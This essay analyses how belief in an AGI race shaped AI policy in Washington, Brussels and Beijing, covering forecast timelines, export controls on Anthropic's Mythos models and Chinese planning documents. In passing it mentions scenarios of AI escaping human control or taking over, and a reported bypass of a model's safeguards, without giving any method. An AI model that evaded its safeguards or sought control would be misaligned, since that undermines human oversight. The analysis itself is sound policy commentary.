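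On the four tests, the language of a race appears throughout the plan, and the race's promoters had direct access to the people who wrote it. Transformer reports that Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and that Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, had been a managing director at Wang's Scale AI. The case is weaker on the counterfactual, because a Republican administration close to business would probably have cut regulation and sped up construction permits without any story about China. The story did more to support the plan's claim on the military budget and the argument against state laws, because it let the administration present a commercial preference as a matter of national security.

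### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

In May 2025, Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his *New York Times* podcast (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Later that month, Vance was the guest and said he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on". When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

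This is better evidence of contact than anything that survives about Toffler and Deng Xiaoping, because a vice president named the text on the record within two months of its publication. But it is hard to find anything he did because of it. He had opposed heavy regulation before the scenario existed, and the *AI Action Plan*, which came out two months after the interview, contained the same policy.

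*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the companies and governments keep racing and lose control of the AI, and in the other they slow down. *AI 2027* describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation", but Vance seems to have come away with the rivalry at least as much as the danger. This is understandable, since China's theft of OpenBrain's model is one of the most exciting parts of the story. Zhao Ziyang had also kept the parts of an imported book that suited him, though he did so deliberately.

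Other contacts came too late to influence the decisions discussed so far. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution reports that Sullivan takes scenarios like *AI 2027* seriously, but Sullivan left office before *AI 2027* came out. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

### A date that moved back and then forward

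*AI 2027* takes its title from the year its authors thought AGI was most likely to arrive, not the year by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving. Many readers assumed they were more certain of the date than they were. A hypothetical forecast might put the chance of arrival at 6 per cent before 2027, 18 per cent in 2027, 14 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, with the remaining half spread thinly over later years. In that forecast, 2027 is the most likely single year, but the cumulative chance does not reach 50 per cent until the end of 2029. When the scenario was published, its authors' median dates for a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030.

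*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from the non-profit AI Futures Project, gives the history of forecasts by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, who both work there. The table shows the year by which each thought AGI had an even chance of arriving.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | none recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
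| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2021, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AGI were 31 years apart. Kokotajlo had already brought his date forward by about four decades since 2018, and Lifland brought his forward by almost three decades over the next four years. A policymaker who had read only one of them in 2021 would have had a very different idea of how much time there was from one who had read only the other. During 2025 both men moved their forecasts later, because progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and because they corrected their model of it.

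Newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the early 2030s with "2027". The forecasters complained that such articles exaggerated the change by comparing their old most likely year with a new median. In the White House, Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". But a forecast that gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030 had not been proved wrong by 2026, and even a complete failure of *AI 2027* would have been little evidence about whether AGI would arrive in 2029.

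The forecasts soon moved back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The group's August forecasts were slightly earlier still.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times, which would put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their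 model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent.

They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They estimate a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

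The 2026 forecast has better evidence than the 2025 scenario, which extended a trend in test scores and assumed that AI would begin to speed up research. The 2026 forecast starts from an estimate that AI is already doing so. Several simple methods, most of which ignore any further acceleration, also point to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But these methods are not independent, because several rely on figures from Anthropic or on researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which the forecasters admit may be too optimistic. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace was possible, and at 1.3 the case for 2027 would be much weaker. The forecasters also published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and said the modelling might contain errors, though probably not large enough to change the conclusion.

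Other people revised their views in the same weeks, and Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had led safety work at the government's AI Safety Institute, thought AIs might be able to take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

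Unlike either administration, Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, or at least slow down, and governments then to make an international agreement. They think that companies are not on course to make an automated researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. The belief that AGI is near has thus been used to argue both for withholding chips from China and for pausing AI development.

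### Mythos and the order of June 2026

The Trump administration began to change its policy in the spring of 2026, when the date by which Kokotajlo gave AGI an even chance of arriving was still years away. Mythos, an Anthropic model, prompted the change. It was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that Anthropic released only a preview, to about fifty companies. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, citing security. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency used Mythos to search for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

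Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that officials discussed an executive order on formally reviewing new models before their release, the Biden policy that Trump had revoked on his first day, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The reviews went to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This was Biden's AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

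The reversal is the clearest case in this history of a capability changing a policy. The officials had heard the story about dangerous AI for years and had mocked it, with Sacks speaking of a "doomer industrial complex". They changed course once they could see what the model did, not because of a better argument. But the story had earlier led Biden's officials to create an institute, whose trained staff were available to do the reviewing. Ma Hong's study group had been similarly useful to Zhao in 1986.

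On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking companies for early access to their most advanced models. Compliance was voluntary, and RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) notes that the order created no licensing requirement. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily sort its customers by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

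The government did not publish the letter, so the government's reasons are known only secondhand. The American Conservative cites an *Axios* report in which a White House official said that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic thought there had been a misunderstanding. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* quotes the company as saying that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

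A less flattering explanation for the order was that the administration was already fighting Anthropic. The company had refused to change a Pentagon contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models, and the Pentagon had then labelled it a supply-chain risk. But parts of the same government were trying to get more access to Mythos, and officials had been worried about its abilities for months. Without access to Lutnick's letter, outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. Lutnick was clearly using his powers in a new way, however. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that export control law governs transfers of sensitive technology, and that he had stretched it to cover the mere use of a model.

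The order does not fit the race story very well either. Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's strategies relied on an alliance of democracies, but Lutnick's letter treated a British bank, a Canadian programmer in California and the Chinese army the same way. The order looks more like an emergency measure against hackers than a move against a rival.

The restriction lasted eighteen days. The Commerce Department first allowed release to certain trusted partners and then ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This left the executive order of 2 June, which let companies refuse to give the government early access to their models.

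### Did industry sell Washington the race?

Mythos made it harder to dismiss AI safety as marketing, as some officials had. The critics of the race were mostly different people, and they were disputing different claims. Mythos showed that AI had become dangerous, and the November figures are good evidence that it is improving very fast. Neither shows that whoever gets AGI first would dominate the world, or that China is trying to get it first. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors object mainly to those two claims. They accept that the risks are serious, which is one of their reasons for wanting Washington and Beijing to cooperate.

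There is strong evidence that companies promoted the race. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he told them that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large contracts from it. By 2026, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

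It is much less clear that Washington needed persuading. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that almost any proposal would go through if its backers invoked China. If so, companies were using a fear that officials already had, much as DARPA's director used worries about Japan to sell a computing programme in 1983. Companies that supported chip controls and companies that opposed them told the same story, and each side won under a different president. The industry's influence is easier to see in the choice between those policies than in the rivalry with China, which would have existed anyway.

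Nearly everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay. It now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in chip, energy and data-centre companies that would profit if he was right. His financial interest does not make him wrong. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than his forecasts about politics. The AI Futures Project depends on donations and grants. Platformer's columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, which he discloses at the top of the article.

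The critics have ties of their own, though not all of these would encourage criticism. *Transformer*'s main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre where the article's author works. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million and funded CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that *Transformer* says shaped Biden's strategy. The magazine therefore had some reason to go easy on the AGI story, but it published a long attack on part of that story.

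Talk of a race may also help make it real. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the *AI Action Plan* came out. A Chinese participant there pointed out that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Vance's question about a pause could have a reassuring answer only if those people first won the argument in Beijing.

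## The European Commission's forecast of human-level reasoning

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference on 20 May 2025 that when officials negotiated the European Union's current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The Commission proposes the EU's laws and manages most of its spending, so a forecast from its president could affect both. Historians needed decades to trace how Toffler's book reached Zhao Ziyang, but in this case a civil liberties group asked the Commission where the forecast came from, and it answered after some delay.

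### An argument for a flexible budget

*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) was about the EU budget, which the EU fixes for seven years at a time, and included only a few lines on AI. Von der Leyen complained that planners in 2019 and 2020 had allocated 90 per cent of the current budget in advance and that less than 4 per cent was flexible. She wanted the 2028 to 2034 budget to leave more undecided. She gave AI as her first example of something nobody could plan for that far ahead, and storms, floods and heatwaves as her second. She also asked for a single European Competitiveness Fund to invest in strategic sectors, including AI.

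Her argument did not depend on the exact date, because a budget that assumed AI would approach human reasoning in 2050 was out of date in 2025 whether the true year was 2026 or 2036. The old assumption had been respectable, since in 2022 Eli Lifland also forecast AGI for 2050.

In July the Commission proposed a budget of €2 trillion, which von der Leyen called "more flexible" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. She would almost certainly have asked for flexibility even without the forecast. Since 2020 her staff had been looking for spare money to deal with a pandemic, an energy crisis and the war in Ukraine, and she described this at length in the same speech.

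### The disclosure and the open letter

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the forecast and received a reply about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people. They were the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal.

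On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen with 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later it had more than 200, working in cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology. The blogger peberanek (2025) reproduces the opening in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*. In it, the signatories called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They named the three executives there but not Bengio. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*, they demanded that von der Leyen retract the sentence, examine future claims about AI rigorously, and make sure that the Commission had independent scientific advice.

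A spokesperson denied that the Commission was forecasting human-level AI for 2026. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the Commission meant only that AI was advancing more quickly than earlier forecasters had expected. This is hard to reconcile with von der Leyen's words "now we expect this to happen already next year", but she had said that AI would "approach" human reasoning, which is less than matching people at everything. A post on the forum LessWrong, *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, had already suggested reading her words as a general shift towards earlier dates rather than a precise prediction.

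The ICCL then complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the disclosure had come from ChatGPT. The Commission replied that its staff used AI every day but that "there is always human oversight", according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The link raises the possibility that officials looked for sources after the ICCL had asked for them. In that case, the list shows what they could find to support the sentence, and nobody outside the Commission knows what the speechwriter had read.

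### AGI in the Commission's plans

The expectation had entered EU policy before the speech. In its *AI Continent Action Plan*, published on 9 April 2025, the Commission expected the next generation of frontier models "to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence" that would match human capabilities. The forecast appears in the section on AI gigafactories, as part of the Commission's explanation of why Europe needs them.

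A gigafactory is a very large data centre for training AI models. The Commission was already setting up smaller ones, called AI Factories, around Europe's public supercomputers, and the best of these had up to 25,000 advanced processors. Each gigafactory would have more than 100,000. In Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen had announced €20 billion for up to five sites, as part of InvestAI, a wider initiative meant to raise €200 billion. Split equally among five sites, €20 billion is €4 billion each, or €40,000 per processor for 100,000 processors. That would probably buy the chips and leave little for buildings and electricity, so the Commission unsurprisingly wanted private partners to pay much of the cost. By September it had received private proposals worth €230 billion, according to ChemXplore's *Keynote by President von der Leyen*.

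Critics also connect the forecast with the "AI first" policy in the Commission's Apply AI strategy, under which organisations should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. Kris Shrishak of the ICCL and Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin, who both backed the letter, cite the plan's sentence on AGI and the "AI first" policy as evidence that executives' speculation was steering the EU. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), they also point to the energy needed for the Commission's plan to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

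Most of this would have existed without any belief in AGI. The EU and its members set up their joint supercomputing body in 2018, and by March 2025 it had chosen sites for 13 AI Factories, part of a €10 billion programme running from 2021 to 2027. TechBriefly (2025) accuses the Commission of accepting the hype about AGI, but traces the plan's approach to a 2021 policy paper. "AI first" only requires AI to be useful in offices and factories, and governments were promoting AI on that basis before ChatGPT.

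The gigafactories are the most likely exception. Helping a hospital read scans doesn't require 100,000 processors in one place. Sites that large make sense for training the largest models, and the promise of AGI was one reason to think that Europe had to train its own. The Commission also wanted to catch up with the United States and China and depend less on foreign suppliers, and those reasons alone might have been enough. Without the AGI story, Europe would probably have had more AI Factories and a smaller version of the gigafactory plan. Huang's company, Nvidia, could be expected to benefit from the gigafactories, since it makes most of the processors that such sites buy.

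The schedule also suggests that officials did not plan around von der Leyen's date. The Commission intended to publish the official call for gigafactories in the last quarter of 2025, so none could have trained a model by the time she expected AI to approach human reasoning. The new budget would not begin until 2028. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations by Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), criticises the Commission from the opposite side to the open letter. It finds that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, and that EU strategies do not match the scale of what might be coming. It urges von der Leyen to commission a report on preparing for AGI.

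### Was the forecast right?

Von der Leyen gave no probability and did not define human reasoning, so nobody can score her forecast numerically. But the year she named is nearly over, and there is good evidence about how close AI has come to human reasoning.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. If approaching human reasoning means reasoning about as well as the best people on some of the hardest problems they have set themselves, the best AI did so in the year von der Leyen had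 forecast.

AI is less impressive on reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of each question. Errors that frequent on simple tasks would worry an employer, even if the model were good at number theory. Occasional random errors would produce roughly this gap, since a model with a 97 per cent chance of being right on each try, and independent errors, gets five tries in a row right about 86 per cent of the time.

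However, 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception rather than reasoning, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. Von der Leyen's forecast was about reasoning, and it was right. A claim that AI in 2026 would match people across all their mental work would have been harder to defend, but the Commission had said in November 2025 that it was not making that claim. The signatories who called her sentence inaccurate were wrong about that, and the 2050 estimate she discarded was wrong by more than two decades.

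### Did the Commission have good grounds?

The dispute confused whether the forecast was true with whether its sources were good. The signatories wrongly inferred from the weak sources that the forecast was false. Someone defending the Commission today might make the reverse mistake and infer from a true forecast that the sources were good.

An executive's prediction is evidence only to the extent that he would be less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will approach human reasoning within two years. She thinks an AI company's chief executive would publicly predict this with a probability of 90 per cent if it were true and 60 per cent if it were false, because the prediction attracts investors either way. Hearing him say it should raise her estimate to about 27 per cent. Two more executives with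 the same incentives would add less than he did. A scientist with nothing to sell, who would make the prediction with a probability of 60 per cent if it were true and 15 per cent if it were false, should raise her estimate from 20 to 50 per cent. Bengio's prediction was therefore stronger evidence for the Commission than the other three together, provided that he had said something close to what von der Leyen said.

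The executives had seen models that nobody else had. Their companies were also investing enormous sums based on the prediction, which was stronger evidence that they believed it than a speech would be. An official could reasonably have given their views some weight, but not have based a forecast on them.

She could also have found better evidence in public. Bengio had led the International AI Safety Report, whose experts included some nominated by the EU, and METR had published the measurements of AI's progress on long tasks that *AI 2027* relied on. The signatories therefore also went too far when, according to CADE's summary, they stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. Some data pointed in that direction, though none justified the word "expect" for 2026.

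Someone who makes a correct forecast on bad grounds may make a false statement the next time. In September 2025 the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said that AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40 per cent. Her source appears to have been a paper by an MIT doctoral student that had been withdrawn in May after an investigation, and Science|Business found that the Commission did not deny this. The signatories were right to demand independent scientific advice, and the Riemann hypothesis does not weaken their case.

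### Losing access to American models

In June 2026 Europeans learned how much they depended on the companies whose executives the Commission had quoted. The American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that commentators said Washington had used its "kill switch" for the first time. Negele and colleagues had estimated that Europe hosted 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its companies' models were six to twelve months behind the best. The Commission ran its own AI tool on cloud contracts with Amazon and Microsoft, to which it had paid nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024.

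The Commission's first response was mild, warning that such measures "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described Europe as "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". Other politicians were angrier. *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), a statement by Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned the decision and called for faster investment in research and computing. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists calls for AI sovereignty from three politicians who otherwise agree on very little: the French centrist Gabriel Attal, the French nationalist Jordan Bardella and the Dutch anti-immigration leader Geert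 Wilders.

Five days after the order, leaders of the G7 countries met technology executives at Evian in France. Trump sat between Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei also attended. Von der Leyen asked for access, telling them it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides that Europeans "can safely use the best AI models". Diplomats discussed providing it by naming "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted close coordination with Washington but said that Europe also had to catch up, according to The National. Before the order, the EU had been negotiating for its cybersecurity agency to use Mythos, and Hürriyet Daily News reported that EU officials would meet Anthropic again in San Francisco that Thursday.

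European researchers disagreed about how to respond. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some call for massive joint investment in European AI, while others answer that Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Gigafactories would only partly resolve this disagreement. Most of their processors would be American for years, since the Commission hoped for European ones only "in due course", and a government that can cut off a model can also stop selling chips. Chips already installed would still work, however, and could run European models that were a few months behind. Europe would then keep some access to AI even if it lost the best models. Austria proposed a third option, asking the Commission to explore establishing Anthropic in the EU, as McCann (2026) reported in *Anthropic in the EU?*. The Americans lifted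 the controls on 30 June, the day his article appeared.

Europe's dependence did not make the Commission more lenient. On 31 July it introduced a team of 38 people to enforce its rules on AI companies, which McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, counts among the most aggressive regulation the industry has faced. In August von der Leyen urged European businesses to make great strides in AI. According to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), she used her annual address on 16 September to call for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential, and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada and Britain. She also said the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development. Because the leading companies are American, she will need their agreement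 or Washington's.

The budget von der Leyen defended in May 2025 was still under negotiation that autumn. On 15 October, a coalition of 59 European scientists and business leaders published an open letter, The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026), which told heads of government that any AI investment they failed to secure in the 2028–2034 budget "will not exist before 2035". Von der Leyen had argued that governments should commit less money in advance because AI was developing so quickly. The signatories also cited the speed of AI, but wanted the money committed now.

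## Artificial general intelligence in Chinese planning

China's legislature passed its latest five-year plan, which sets economic priorities to 2030, on 12 March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one, by the count of Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Translators disagree about whether half a sentence in it refers to AGI. By the time the plan passed, American companies had spent years warning Washington that China was racing to build AGI.

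### The 2017 plan and a word with two meanings

The State Council published China's first national AI plan on 20 July 2017. Under the plan, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The planners expected the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030. The uses they listed included factories, hospitals, courts and national defence.

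The plan's research topics included models of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general or usable for many purposes. The whole phrase is also the usual Chinese translation of AGI, so it can describe either a program that drafts letters, translates and answers questions or a machine that matches people at almost everything. DigiChina translated the phrase as "common AI". Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, translated it as "general artificial intelligence" in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025).

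The modest meaning is more likely for 2017, because the phrase appears in a list of technical topics such as decision-making with incomplete information. Johnson treats it as the start of China's pursuit of AGI, but contradicts this by writing that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not name AGI. The planners were ambitious even without the term, asking elsewhere for systems combining people and machines whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

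### Xi's remarks and the AI Plus targets

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first since 2018. An anonymous writer in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains that Party officials choose an expert, who may rehearse the lecture three times, and that the leader then uses his closing remarks to tell the bureaucracy what he thinks. Sessions usually confirm a policy rather than start one.

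Xinhua's official report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), says Xi Jinping called for AI development "strongly oriented toward applications". He wanted China to master advanced chips and basic software to end its dependence on foreigners, and to "win superiority" in the field. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks", but did not mention AGI.

Specialists writing about the session in DigiChina's *Forum* drew different conclusions. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Xi believed China could win through adoption, without racing to an "elusive" AGI. Helen Toner of CSET pointed out that the report also left out large language models, so the omission of AGI may only reflect how slowly official language changes. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought Chinese leaders increasingly believed that the United States was racing to AGI to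 gain a decisive advantage and use it against China. If he is right, they had treated the American story as evidence of American intentions, whether or not they believed its forecast. This is his inference, since Xi's published remarks do not mention the United States.

Four months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main target is a penetration rate for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents of above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered the era of an "intelligent economy".

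Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that the document did not mention AGI or chips. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, he said the government understood the importance of both but put more emphasis on spreading AI. He was wrong about chips, because the State Council asked for "breakthrough innovation" in them and for very large computing clusters. He appears to have been right about AGI, since even Johnson, who thinks the document made AGI a national goal, quotes no passage that names it.

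The targets are easier to meet than they look. The United States Studies Centre in Australia found no guidance on how officials would measure penetration. The State Council counts AI smartphones, computers, cars and home appliances among the new devices, so people replacing their phones would raise the figure without any help from planners. In December 2026 Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported planning commission data that put AI's penetration of key industries above 80 per cent. This measure differs from the one in the target and may be loose. If 80 of 100 factories each used one AI camera to spot scratched parts, an official could report 80 per cent penetration, although AI did almost none of the work.

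### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The March 2026 plan mentions general AI in a section on algorithms. In Euclera's English translation, the planners encourage AI that handles images and sound, AI agents, robots and groups of cooperating machines, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese original, quoted in the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has "explore" without "actively". The disputed phrase, translated here as "general AI", is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the same as in 2017.

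Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues in ChinaTalk that the phrase's meaning has changed. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, she points to the next sentence, where the planners call for "general-purpose large models" alongside models for particular industries. They used *tongyong* in both terms, but treated the large models as something China already had and the other technology as something it still had to find a path to. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, disagrees in the 2026 DigiChina forum. She thinks the phrase means "general-purpose" AI, where "general" describes the tool's range of uses rather than any resemblance to a human mind.

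Qian has the better argument about the sentence. Costigan's definition also matters less than it seems, because a tool that could do nearly every job would be AGI under most definitions. But the passage commits the state to very little, since it has no date, budget or target. The government's work report for 2026, which sets tasks for a single year, omits the phrase, and Costigan infers that the planners regard AGI as a longer-term aim. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the passage the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. In it, Kendra Schaefer reads "explore" as a hedge by officials who doubt that building ever larger models is the only route to AGI, or who do not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea.

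The plan's goals for brain science also include a less noticed phrase, "brain-inspired general intelligence system", listed between treatments for brain diseases and new drugs. Someone involved in the planning evidently wanted machines modelled on the brain, but the plan sets no date for this goal either.

### Three readings of the same documents

Most Western specialists, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, long held that China wanted to spread useful applications and was not pursuing AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (September 2025) called the race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argued that Chinese companies were competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. The adoption targets, Xi's remarks and Gong's explanation support this reading.

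Johnson thinks it misses half of the strategy. In his view, the Party sees research on the most advanced models and the spread of applications as one project, in which applications pay for the research and keep the public content. His best evidence comes from cities and provinces. In 2020 Beijing's government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In May 2023 the city published measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI", nearly the same words national planners used three years later. The similarity suggests, but doesn't prove, that national planners took the phrase from the city.

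Johnson's other evidence is weaker. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in "general artificial intelligence innovation application", but the word "application" suggests they were looking for uses of existing models. He describes AI Plus as promoting "applied AGI", but the term is his, not the State Council's. He also quotes the head of Alibaba on AGI as evidence of what the Party thinks. He expects Beijing to promote large models as "cyberneticist operating systems" for the economy, and compares such schemes to Chile's Project Cybersyn in a footnote. This prediction fits AI Plus better than it fits a race to AGI, because a government can run factories and public services on models far short of human ability.

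Qian's view falls between these two. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but have not organised policy around it. Policymakers mostly want AI to solve more immediate problems, such as a shrinking workforce, but given the 2026 wording, one can no longer say that they ignore AGI. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* similarly concludes that the central government has not yet chosen one path. This reading fits the documents best, including AI Plus, in which the State Council asks for "multi-path" research on models.

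### Following the computing power

How a government allocates computing power would be better evidence of its aims than its vocabulary. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips need to be close together. Running finished models for factories and offices is easier to divide among distant data centres. A government racing to AGI would therefore gather its best chips in a few places and give them to one or two laboratories, while one that mainly wanted to spread applications would make modest amounts of computing cheap for as many customers as possible.

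Chinese policy mostly looks like the second kind. Schaefer explains that the national computing network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity, so that China gets more out of its chips. Cities from Beijing to Chengdu give AI companies vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting computing power. *American Affairs* values a standard voucher at $140,000 to $200,000, which would cover little of the cost of training a leading model. The national AI investment fund started with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, and provinces must add their own money. According to Brookings, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in spending for 2026, about eighty times as much. The comparison is rough because Chinese companies and banks are also investing.

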